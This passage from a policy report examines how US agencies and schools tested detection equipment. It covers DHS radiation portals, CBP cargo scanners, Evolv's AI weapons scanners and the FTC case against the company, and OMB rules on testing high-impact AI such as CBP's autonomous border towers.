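| Follow-up inspection | Harmless goods | Clear trucks faster on average |

GAO objected that the criteria required only a marginal improvement in detecting threats. The office replied that the old portals already detected some materials every time, which left no room for improvement. That is a fair defense of some criteria in the table, but not of the one for enriched uranium, which the old portals were weak at detecting.

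The Energy Department's guidance on what the old portals had to detect assumed that smugglers would use light shielding. Officials told GAO that they had based this assumption on the limits of the equipment, not on what smugglers could do. A new portal could therefore meet the standard and still miss uranium in a moderately shielded box.

The 2008 tests in Nevada were much better. Vendors did not help run them, and the office did no preliminary runs with the threat objects used in the formal tests. CBP officers operated the handheld devices and followed their normal procedure as far as conditions allowed.

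The office and CBP also made each stage of testing depend on the one before. A portal could not move on with any critical or severe fault, or with more than 10 faults that needed a workaround. CBP, which would have to use the portals, made the final decision on how serious each fault was. In SBInet, the program office had left that decision to Boeing. One of the two remaining vendors had problems so serious that it fell months behind.

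In these tests, the new portals detected lightly shielded nuclear material better than the old ones, but their advantage shrank when the shielding was slightly heavier. The testers never combined shielding with naturally radioactive goods, although a smuggler might well use both.

The office could have simulated more cases by adding the radiation pattern of a bomb material to recordings of real cargo. It had about 7,000 usable recordings from a seaport but did not plan to finish this work before certification. The office thought the physical tests were enough. GAO had the stronger argument, because those tests covered so few hiding methods.

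### What real cargo revealed

CBP began field tests at border crossings and seaports in January 2009. The new portal was meant mainly to reduce follow-up inspections, but it sent more trucks to them than the old one did, and CBP stopped the test after about two weeks. Engineers then raised the software's alarm thresholds.

When CBP tried again that summer, referrals fell by about 70 percent, short of the required 80, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013). At a port with 600 harmless alarms a day, that would leave 180 trucks to inspect instead of 120. Most of the remaining referrals were false warnings of bomb material, which required a thorough search. Higher thresholds may also have weakened detection, so the 2008 Nevada results may no longer have applied to the revised software.

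During the same test, one of the new portals shut down without alerting the officer. CBP still screened the trucks because it was running the old portals alongside the new ones. In normal use, officers would have let the trucks through unscreened.

In February 2010, the office announced that it would pursue the portals only for follow-up inspection, where its acting director said they had beaten the criteria by wide margins. That autumn, the portals failed the field test for this use, missing 6 of 10 requirements. They did not always start in the morning or keep running all day, and at certain hours direct sunlight interfered with them. They also produced so many false warnings that testers sometimes had to stop because trucks were backing up.

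### The cost case and the end of the program

The office's 2006 analysis had justified the portals mainly by the delays they would save shippers. GAO later estimated the full plan at about $3.1 billion, up from the original $1.2 billion, and a smaller 2008 version at about $2.1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies thought the costs would probably exceed the savings to commerce. The remaining justification was a lower risk of nuclear attack, a benefit the office had not tried to measure.

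The Academies suggested a break-even calculation as one way around this. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, a $2 billion program would pay for itself by cutting the chance of one by 0.2 percentage points over its lifetime. Officials would still have to judge whether a portal that struggled with more than light shielding could reduce the risk that much. When DHS gave up on using the portals for the first screening of all trucks, the projected cost fell to about $350 million, but the program also lost most of the savings that had justified it.

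In February 2011, a DHS board concluded that the portals were unsuitable because trucks would have to pass through at an average of 2 miles per hour, which CBP said it could not enforce. Officials could not show GAO any data to support this, and the office's acting director later said that truck weigh stations could enforce that speed. The portals had also failed field tests, which was a better reason to stop the program.

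Magnuson reports in *Radiation detection Portal program comes to an end* that the office's director, Warren Stern, told a House subcommittee in July 2011, "We will not seek certification or large scale deployment". Napolitano confirmed the cancellation that October. DHS ordered a review, which listed 32 lessons from the program, including that each stage should begin when the previous one is complete rather than on a set date. The department could not produce such a review for any other cancelled program, including SBInet.

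### Did the certification condition work as a brake?

The condition appears to have worked, since no Secretary certified the portals and DHS never bought them in large numbers. But its wording alone would not have stopped a certification based on the 2007 tests. Auditors had to examine how the office had run those tests, and GAO's testimony led to a second round.

In later notes to its *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, GAO attributed the condition at least partly to the flaws in the 2007 tests, but the condition became law four months before those tests began. In the 2008 act, Congress did respond to the criticism by bringing in the National Academy of Sciences. It wanted the Academy to help validate the earlier tests and support later ones, according to the National Academies' *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011).

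The 80 percent figure was probably the most useful part of the standard. Without a figure, a Secretary could have defended certifying a system that cut referrals by 70 percent, which sounds like a significant increase in effectiveness. But DHS had written the standard and could rewrite it, and the standard did not address cost. It also did not specify test objects, so it could not by itself have prevented another test with familiar materials.

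### Cargo scanners with three measures of uptime

CBP also uses large X-ray scanners at land crossings to look for drugs and other contraband in vehicles. Officers study the images and send suspicious vehicles for inspection. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (September 2025) recommended that CBP clearly define all of the scanners' key performance parameters and report results for them.

In 2015, CBP set three parameters for the scanners: they had to be available 95 percent of the time, and CBP had to inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and cargo containers and maintain "100 percent inspection" of targeted cargo and mail. Officials told GAO that they had never reported results for the last two because they did not know how the agency had meant to define or measure them. They did report availability, and only 51 percent of scanners met that target in fiscal year 2024.

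CBP agreed with the recommendation. By January 2026 it had replaced the two unclear parameters with the average time between failures and the average length of an outage, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. The new measures show whether a scanner has many short outages or a few long ones, which availability alone does not. But availability can be calculated from the other two, so only two of the three parameters are independent, and both are about whether the machine is running.

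The DHS Inspector General found that 166 of the 361 large scanners installed along the Mexican border were out of order at some point in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. New scanners have also failed acceptance tests at the crossings because the factory tests left out heat, sand and wind. Some interfere with nearby radiation portals, which a test of the scanner alone would miss.

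None of the parameters covers how often officers using a scanner find hidden drugs, or how often they stop a vehicle for nothing. CBP could measure the first by hiding dummy packages in vehicles, and its existing figures partly show the second. In fiscal year 2024, officers sent almost 28,000 passenger vehicles for further inspection based on scans taken before the inspection booth. In the year to May 2025, the scanners used for those vehicles contributed to 48 seizures. These figures suggest roughly one seizure for every 600 vehicles referred, though the periods only partly overlap.

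## AI weapons scanners in schools and the New York subway

School districts and city police departments also buy detection equipment, but they usually have no test office or auditors like those who challenged the radiation portals. Many have chosen Express, a scanner that the Massachusetts company Evolv Technologies sells as an AI alternative to the metal detector. By November 2024, Express was in more than 800 schools in 40 states, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive marketing.

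### What the scanner does and what Evolv promised

People walk through Express without stopping. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects they are carrying, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), issued when the FTC acted against the company. Software then decides whether an object looks like a weapon. The buyer sets the scanner's sensitivity, which involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as setting a border tower's alert threshold.

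Evolv told buyers that visitors would not have to take off coats or backpacks or empty their pockets. The FTC alleged that the company also promised to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In 2021 its chief executive, Peter George, said Evolv had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives."

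According to the FTC's complaint, which EFF quoted, Express responds only to metal, and the company's claim that it is not a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction". That slightly overstates the case, since software that can tell a pistol from a phone would be a real improvement. The buyer needs to know how often Express can do this, especially since EFF put its price at about five times that of a traditional detector.

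### The evaluation behind the sales claims

Evolv's main evidence was a March 2022 report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi. Evolv called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party". Practitioners scored the Express scanner against a list of criteria during a field exercise at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. Express received 2.84 points out of 3.

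IPVM, a research firm that investigates security equipment, obtained more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts through a public records request. The documents included a draft agreement naming Evolv as the exercise's sponsor, according to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*. Two people familiar with the costs estimated the fee at about $20,000. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the exercise, so it had more control over its test than the radiation portal vendors, who had only rehearsed with the test materials.

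Evolv received the draft results in December 2021 and complained that they were lower than expected. Over the next three months, its executives worked with NCS4 on at least 14 drafts. NCS4 published a 25-page report and kept the full results in a private 52-page version.

| Finding in the private version | What the public report contained |
|---|---|
| Express missed large knives 42 percent of the time in 24 passes, and scored 1.3 out of 3 | No separate knife score |
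| It detected 92 percent of passes with very small pistols | No separate score for them |
| Evaluators recommended "full transparency" with customers about the knife results | Recommendation left out |

An evaluator noted in an early draft that Express could not detect metals without iron, such as aluminum and lead. IPVM reported that Evolv successfully pushed to have the comment removed. The evaluators did not test laptops or umbrellas, and an Evolv executive changed a warning that such objects "will" cause false alerts to say that they "may".

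The private version rated eight kinds of metal detection separately, but the public version gave only their average, 2.7, which hid the 1.3 for knives. If the eight counted equally, the other seven must have averaged 2.9. The overall score also gave an icon for a lost connection as much weight as knife detection.

A miss rate of 42 percent in 24 passes means about 10 misses. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. IPVM reports an overall detection rate for knives of 53 percent instead of 58, perhaps because it averaged the rates for individual knives. Neither figure comes close to supporting a claim to detect all weapons, even though the evaluators used one of the scanner's highest sensitivity settings.

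NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly, saying it used tracked changes only to collect feedback and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. Evolv said it had never asked for a change to a score. But IPVM found an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete the score for the scanner's audible alarm, which NCS4 kept. NCS4 said that its exercise reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities". That accurately describes a stadium exercise with about two dozen passes per weapon, but Evolv had advertised the report as validation.

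Evolv also argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a "blueprint". This concern has some merit, and the BBC chose not to report which knives got through. But an overall detection rate gives an attacker little help and is the figure a buyer most needs. Evolv offered the private version to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. A buyer without a security expert may not have known to ask for it, and those who signed could not have compared the results publicly with anyone else's.

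Evolv's account of British testing was also unreliable. In 2022 it told the BBC that a UK government body had tested its technology, according to the BBC's *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reported that Evolv later changed its claims to "better reflect the process taken".

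### Utica

In March 2022, the month the public report appeared, the school board in Utica, New York, bought Express scanners for 13 schools for $3.7 million, or about $285,000 a school. The district installed them over the summer. BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* mentions no trial by the district before the purchase.

On October 31, a student at Proctor High School stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo, in the head, neck, back and hand. A source at the school who had seen the security footage told the BBC that the attacker had walked through the scanners with the knife. The FTC gives the knife's length as seven inches and the BBC as more than nine, perhaps because one measured the blade and the other the whole knife.

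School officials then raised the sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50 percent, according to the FTC's complaint as Gizmodo reported it. The FTC presumably meant the share of unarmed students who set off the scanner. The district later replaced the scanners at Proctor with 10 metal detectors, which cost another $250,000, The Intercept (2023) reported. The other 12 schools kept Express because the district could not afford to remove it. Staff there later found three knives on students, each time because someone had tipped them off.

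Brian Nolan, the superintendent, said an internal investigation had found that Express "was not designed to detect knives" and that Evolv had not told the district which knives it could find. George has said the company tells customers about all of the system's limitations. Nolan had become acting superintendent only 10 days before the stabbing, so his account is weak evidence of what Evolv told the board in March. But Evolv had received the knife results three months before Utica's purchase, and it did not answer when the BBC asked whether it had told schools about them.

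A trial in a school doorway could have exposed the problem in minutes. If Express detects a large knife 58 percent of the time, a staff member walking through five times with a kitchen knife would have had about a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one miss (1 − 0.58^5). The district could then have refused the scanners or bought them only to find guns.

Htoo sued Evolv in 2023, alleging that it had misrepresented its technology, according to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023). Evolv said it sincerely regretted the incident.

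### Thirty days in the subway

Mayor Eric Adams announced in March 2024 that New York would try Express in the subway, and said he expected every turnstile to be able to spot a gun eventually. That month, George told investors that Evolv did not consider subways a good place for the scanners. The police ran a free 30-day pilot at 20 stations that summer.

The police released a four-sentence statement about the subway trial two months after it ended, following repeated requests from reporters. They had made 2,749 scans, with 118 false positives, and recovered 12 knives and no guns, according to City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024). ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reported that the statement left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused.

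The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the pilot, called it "objectively a failure". Stoic Point Capital Management, a hedge fund that had invested in Evolv, called it a success because "zero guns" had passed through. The results support neither verdict. Riders could decline the scan and use another turnstile, as Sommerfeldt pointed out in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways*, so anyone carrying a gun could easily avoid it. The police reported no checks on riders who set off no alarm, so it is unclear whether no guns came through or the scanners missed some.

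Officers could have tested this by carrying unloaded guns and knives through the scanners, much as CBP could have sent staff past the Project 28 towers. If the scanners had detected a gun on all of 59 passes, that would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the detection rate for such guns was above 95 percent. The pilot averaged about 92 scans a day across all 20 stations, so 59 more would have taken less than a day.

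### Why most alerts are false when weapons are rare

If each knife came from a separate alert, the scanners produced 130 alerts in the pilot, and 12 of them, or 9 percent, were for actual knives. Yet only 4.3 percent of scans produced a false alarm, which makes the scanners sound accurate.

Both figures are correct because riders without a weapon vastly outnumber those with one. In the hypothetical example below, 10,000 people walk through a scanner that detects 90 percent of weapons and wrongly flags 4.3 percent of people without one.

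| People carrying a weapon | Real alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 426 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 430 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | 430 | 0.2% |

Detecting more weapons barely raises the share of alerts that are real. At the same false alarm rate, if one person in 1,000 carries a weapon, only about 2 percent of alerts would be real even with a scanner that never missed one. For half of its alerts to be real, a scanner that detects 90 percent of weapons would have to flag only about one in 1,100 harmless people. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a school that does not know how often its students carry weapons.

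A low share of real alerts can still be acceptable. Eleven quick bag checks for each knife may be a good use of an officer's time, and searching riders at random would probably take far more checks to find one. But if all of the subway's more than 3 million daily riders went through scanners, officers would face about 129,000 false alarms a day at the pilot's rate. EFF also warned that an officer who expects to find an armed person may hurt someone who is unarmed.

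The scanners give more false alarms in schools because students carry laptops and metal binders. At Utica's 50 percent rate, a school with 1,000 students would have 2,500 false alarms in a five-day week. To find one knife brought in that week, guards would have to search every flagged bag with equal care. Donald Maye of IPVM thought the subway's much lower rate of 4.3 percent meant that the police had probably chosen a low sensitivity, which would also make the scanners miss more weapons. The police did not disclose the setting, so another city could not use the subway's rate to predict its own results.

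### The FTC settlement

On November 26, 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv together with a settlement. It alleged that the company had made false or unsupported claims about Express, and that the scanner failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity. It also alleged that Evolv had concealed that it helped design the NCS4 exercise and remove negative findings from the report. The complaint supports IPVM's account, but no court ruled on the allegations, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied them.

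On December 5, a judge signed the court order in FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). It allows Evolv to make claims about detection, false alarms, labor costs and test results only if they are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them, meaning objective work by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The NCS4 report would probably not qualify as such evidence, given the center's description of it. EFF and NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* incorrectly described the order as banning these claims altogether.

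The order also let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of a notice from Evolv. The contracts otherwise ran for several years with no right to cancel, as Holyoak (2024) noted in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. A school that signed one gave up its leverage before it knew how the scanner would perform, much as a federal agency does when it accepts a tower before the operational test. Holyoak backed the complaint but argued that the FTC had no authority to create a right to cancel. Ferguson disagreed, in part because the order only stopped future payments and did not refund past ones.

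The right covered only schools that signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023. Utica's board bought its scanners in March 2022, probably just too early to qualify. The order also excluded any school that had bought 15 or more units or run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. Excluding schools that ran pilots makes sense for false alarms, which staff see every morning, but much less sense for missed weapons, since New York's pilot also lasted 30 days and could not show how many the scanners missed.

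Evolv said the case concerned past marketing and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). The statement about effectiveness is true only in the sense that the FTC sued over marketing claims and did not try to take Express off the market. The company also said it had always encouraged customers to test the technology independently, which is good advice for schools that have not yet signed a contract.

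### Schools that kept the scanners

Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that many schools stayed with Evolv after the settlement. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund held Evolv stock and stood to profit if the price rose. According to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, the Granite School District in Utah called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and said weapons on campus had fallen since the scanners arrived. Students may well leave a knife at home if they expect a search, but a school that counts only the weapons it finds would also see a fall if students learned that knives got through. Granite pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for guards, so guards make up more than three-quarters of the cost.

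In Rockford, Illinois, the school district spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. District data showed that the scanners had found five knives and had repeatedly flagged laptops, according to NBC Chicago. The scanners can therefore detect some knives, but these finds do not show how many knives students carried past them.

Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, including in education and health care, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In June 2026 DHS gave the company's bag scanner a designation under the SAFETY Act, a federal law that limits a seller's liability if its product fails in a terrorist attack. Evolv's Express scanner already had one, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*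 (2026). In 2022 George cited the Express designation to investors, alongside the NCS4 score, as validation of the technology. The designation does not give schools the scanner's detection rate for kitchen knives.

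## Federal rules on testing AI before use

Since 2024, federal agencies have had general rules on testing AI before use. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. They cover CBP but not school districts, so they would not have protected Utica.

OMB issued the first set of these rules in March 2024, under President Biden, as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to report which of their AI systems affected people's rights or safety, apply minimum safeguards to those systems, and stop using any that did not meet them, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The safeguards included an impact assessment, a test in real-world conditions and an independent evaluation, as New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* describes.

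In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced these rules with two memos. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) covers how agencies use AI, and its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers how they buy it. OMB kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments and monitoring but merged the two categories, rights and safety, into one called "high-impact", according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

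Both memos still appear to be in force. They were on the White House list of OMB memoranda in July 2026, and no later memo on the list appears, from its title, to replace them. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) adds to the buying rules, but it concerns large language models, the software behind chatbots, rather than towers.

### Which uses count as high-impact

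Under the memo on using AI, a system is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact. In law enforcement, these include tracking individuals, tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces, and detecting weapons.

An autonomous tower tracks people and vehicles for a law enforcement agency, so this use seems to be on the list. But the presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, which is the point in dispute. An agency can avoid the presumption by arguing that its software only helps someone else decide. If it does so, an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision with its justification.

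OMB did not define "principal basis". Just Security argued that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the predominant one, which is the natural reading of "a". A footnote in the memo on buying AI makes this less clear by paraphrasing the definition as "the primary basis", a narrower test, although it refers readers to the other memo for the meaning.

### How DHS classifies its towers

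DHS accepts that the towers are AI. DHS (2023) told Congress about more than 200 of them in testimony on its use of AI. Joshua Powell, CBP's deputy chief AI officer, said in the podcast *Future Ready Insights into CBP's Emerging Requirements* that the towers were on the public inventory of AI uses that agencies must publish every year.

DHS does not treat autonomous surveillance towers as a use of AI that needs the safeguards for rights and safety. Its 2024 inventory listed 158 active AI uses and classified 39 as affecting rights or safety. The other uses included an autonomous CBP system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles on the border, a description that fits the towers. According to Just Security, DHS decided that this system did not affect rights because an agent reviews its output before making a decision. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From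 the Southern Border* (2026) gave a related reason, that the towers only detect and do not identify individuals. EFF objects that the towers take high-resolution images, which the government could analyze later.

The second reason is weak under the current rules because OMB lists the tracking of individuals separately from face recognition and other biometric identification. A tower can therefore be on the list without identifying the people it tracks.

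Human review is a better argument, but it covers only what the tower reports. An agent who looks at the picture can see that the "person" is a cow, so nobody gets arrested because of the software alone. But if 100 people walk past and the tower reports 85, agents can check only those 85 alerts. Nobody comes for the other 15 because the software missed them. If one of them is dying of heat, the effect on safety is plainly significant.

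OMB seems to have had such cases in mind. Under its memo, an AI use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, and the risks that count include those that arise when an AI application "silently declines to take an action". The memo also presumes that fire and life safety systems in buildings are high-impact, and those systems also do the most damage when they fail to give a warning. CBP justifies the towers partly as a way to find and rescue people. This weakens the objection DHS could make that calling every sensor high-impact would create too much paperwork, though that objection would be fair for devices such as motion lights.

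Agencies have the same discretion in more recent inventories. Of the active uses DHS published in January 2026, 51 were high-impact, 108 were not, and 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the technology only supported a decision. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 83 uses at CBP, 49 of them for law enforcement.

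DHS owes the public a written justification if it puts the towers among the 46, but not if it puts them among the 108. However, FedScoop reported that CBP gave no reason when it later moved an identity-checking tool for travelers out of the high-impact group.

### What the inventory discloses about testing

Because DHS has exempted the towers, CBP does not have to show that they passed the tests OMB requires for high-impact AI. The public might not have learned much more under a different classification. In the 2024 inventory, every CBP system that affected rights or safety and had no extension had the same paragraph, which stated that CBP had tested the system in "operational or real-world environments" and dealt with the risks, and that the details might be too sensitive to publish. New America found that DHS reported performance metrics for only 16 percent of its contracted uses.

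CBP can reasonably keep specific weak spots secret, as with the weapons scanners, but it could safely publish an average detection rate and say who ran the test.

GAO (2024) reported that DHS plans to check its AI-enabled detection technology for bias. The check could show whether the software misses some groups of people more often than others, but not whether it misses too many people overall.

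### What a test would have to show

If DHS classed the towers as high-impact, CBP would need to test them before use in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". CBP would also need an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with existing methods, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and cost. An official would have to sign to accept the risk.

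The comparison with existing methods would be new for the towers. CBP would have to support the expected benefit with specific metrics or a qualitative analysis, for example by comparing the towers with agents reading footprints on a dirt road. But the qualitative option is a loophole because agents' opinions could satisfy it, and the Army's test of SBInet showed how far such opinions can differ from measurements.

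OMB does not specify a pass mark, a sample size, or the weather and terrain in which to test. A rule covering every kind of federal AI could hardly do so, so the agency makes the most important choices itself.

OMB's requirement for independent review is also weak. The reviewer must work inside the agency and must not have been involved in developing the system. DHS's own rules for major purchases are stricter, since a test agent must also be independent of the program and the users. Under OMB's rule, a Border Patrol official who had lobbied for more towers could review them if he had not helped develop them. The reviewer examines the assessment but does not run the test, and the official responsible may accept the risk despite the reviewer's objections.

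After deployment, agencies must monitor for changes in the system or its surroundings, and their impact assessments must provide for reassessment after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Adding autonomous software to an old camera tower would almost certainly qualify. It is harder to tell whether a weekly update to the classifier qualifies, because nobody knows whether the old evaluation has become misleading without testing the new version.

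### The deadline, pilots and waivers

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met the minimum practices, and they had to stop using any that did not. The rules covered existing AI as well as new purchases, so towers that CBP installed in 2018 would have needed the same review as new ones.

During the one-year grace period, an agency can label an AI system high-impact and use it before the required safeguards are in place. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another DHS agency, gave that label to its face-recognition app Mobile Fortify. In January 2026, about eight months after agents began using the app, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or established a fail-safe, according to FedScoop.

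Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. People should also be able to opt out where possible, though this is hardly practical for someone crossing a desert. The exemption could have covered the four or five towers in the San Diego trial, but it would have been hard to apply to the 60 towers CBP had by July 2020.

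An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

A revised DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the department's chief AI officer more discretion. The officer may waive any of its requirements, even the ban on certain uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the privacy and civil rights offices have no independent review and that the waivers never expire. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy,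 so OMB's yearly certification should still apply to OMB's minimum practices, but Bowman's criticism holds for the rules that DHS added.

CBP does not need a waiver for the towers as long as DHS classifies them below high-impact. Classifying a system this way may be easier for any agency than getting a waiver, because the classification does not come up for renewal each year. CBP's AI directive, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (2025), requires impact assessments for systems that affect safety, so whether the towers need one also depends on how CBP classifies them.

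### The contract terms

The memo on buying AI is more useful for the towers, because most of its terms apply whether or not a system is high-impact. An agency must test, "to the greatest extent practicable", the products that bidders offer. It should also seek demonstrations in conditions close to those of real use, which a test with two employees walking through short grass would not provide.

The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. In independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. This rule addresses the mistake made in the 2007 tests of radiation portals, when vendors rehearsed with the test materials.

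The two memos are in some tension here. The memo on using AI allows an agency that cannot access a vendor's model to give the vendor evaluation data and collect the results. The data is then no longer hidden from the vendor, so the agency needs new data for the next test.

An agency may also let the vendor do the testing if the agency oversees the work closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. SBInet's component tests would have had trouble meeting this requirement, since only about a third of the sampled test cases listed their inputs.

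OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version of the software meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. CBP can leave this term out, although it is the most important one for learned software and the clearest available protection against an update that makes every tower worse at once.

OMB is firmer about data, requiring contracts to permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents. CBP would have to agree openly in the contract before Anduril could use CBP's stored pictures to improve software it sells to others. This partly answers EFF's objection that the public pays to improve a company's product.

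These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals after that date. OMB did not mention new orders under older contracts, so CBP could argue that orders under its 2023 contract with Elbit, GDIT and Advanced Technology Systems are exempt. It is also unclear when CBP asked for Anduril's December 2025 offer, so the terms may not cover it. The General Services Administration has since written its own AI-specific contract language, which did not take effect until October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

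### How the Defense Department does it

OMB's memos do not cover AI in national security systems, and the Defense Department does not have to inventory its individual uses of AI. Major weapons fall under a stricter rule, section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code. A program may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed an operational test, in which the contractor's employees generally may not take part. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the buyers, approves the test plan and reports to Congress on whether the test was adequate and the weapon effective.

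Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing, and further testing after a system changes. In December 2024 the department added Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Section 4171 would not apply to a border tower even if the Pentagon bought it, because a tower is not a weapon. But if DHS had followed the same principle, it could not have approved full production of the Integrated Fixed Towers in 2012, more than three years before the user test at Nogales.

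In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the defense test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and nonessential work that no law required, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programs.

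The armed services run most of the tests, so the cut leaves the testers in place and removes people who check their plans and results. This is a saving if the checks duplicate each other. SBInet is a reason to doubt that they do, because outside checkers documented how many changes Boeing's testers had made.

### What the rules would have required of each purchase

OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the federal testing rules probably would not have covered most of the purchases with the best-documented failures.

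| Purchase | Do the AI rules cover it? | What they would have required before use |
|---|---|---|
| Project 28 and SBInet | Probably not | Nothing |
| Integrated Fixed Towers | Probably not, since operators identify the targets | Nothing |
| Radiation portals | Probably not, if the software only compared readings with a library | Nothing |
| Anduril's first trials | Yes, as a pilot | Certification by the chief AI officer, safeguards where practicable |
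| Anduril's standard towers | Yes | If high-impact, a realistic test, an impact assessment and an internal review; as DHS classes them, none of these |
| Towers under new contracts | Yes | The same, plus a test of the bidders' products and regular evaluation on data hidden from the vendor |

The definition also does not match the 2025 condition on tower funding, which accepts any "other algorithms" as a basis for autonomy. A tower that runs on hand-written rules could qualify for the funding without being subject to OMB's testing requirements.

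DHS decides whether towers that use learned software are high-impact, and CBP or DHS would design the test, choose the reviewer and accept the risk. Outsiders have few ways to challenge these decisions, although OMB can ask to see the written reasons when an agency rebuts the presumption. The memo lets a chief AI officer revisit a classification at any time, so the quickest remedy would be for DHS to reclassify its autonomous towers as high-impact, which would bring them under the testing rules.

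## A worked test plan for an AI-enabled tower

OMB's memos leave the pass mark, the number of trials and the test conditions to each agency. CBP could set all three for an autonomous tower in a test plan that its program office could run. The figures below are illustrative, and CBP would have to work out its own figures with Border Patrol agents, but the arithmetic applies to any tower.

### A requirement someone can test

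Leber and Pibida (2020), in *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems*, a guide that DHS sponsored, explain that a testable requirement consists of a performance threshold and the confidence the buyer needs that the product meets it. Project 28's standard of 95 percent, plus or minus 5, did not specify a confidence level, distance, weather or terrain. The Pentagon's main rules for buying software are less specific about acceptance criteria for AI, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), though supplementary guidance fills the gap.

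For a tower that has to find people on foot, a complete requirement might look like this.

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Probability of detection | The tower alerts agents to at least 90 percent of walkers across 12 conditions, with 90 percent confidence |
| Weakest condition | It misses no more than 5 of 22 walkers in any one condition |
| False alarm rate | No more than 9 a day over 30 days, with 90 percent confidence, and separate counts for calm, windy and wet days |
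| Alert delay | An alert that reaches an agent's phone more than two minutes after the walker enters the covered ground counts as a miss |

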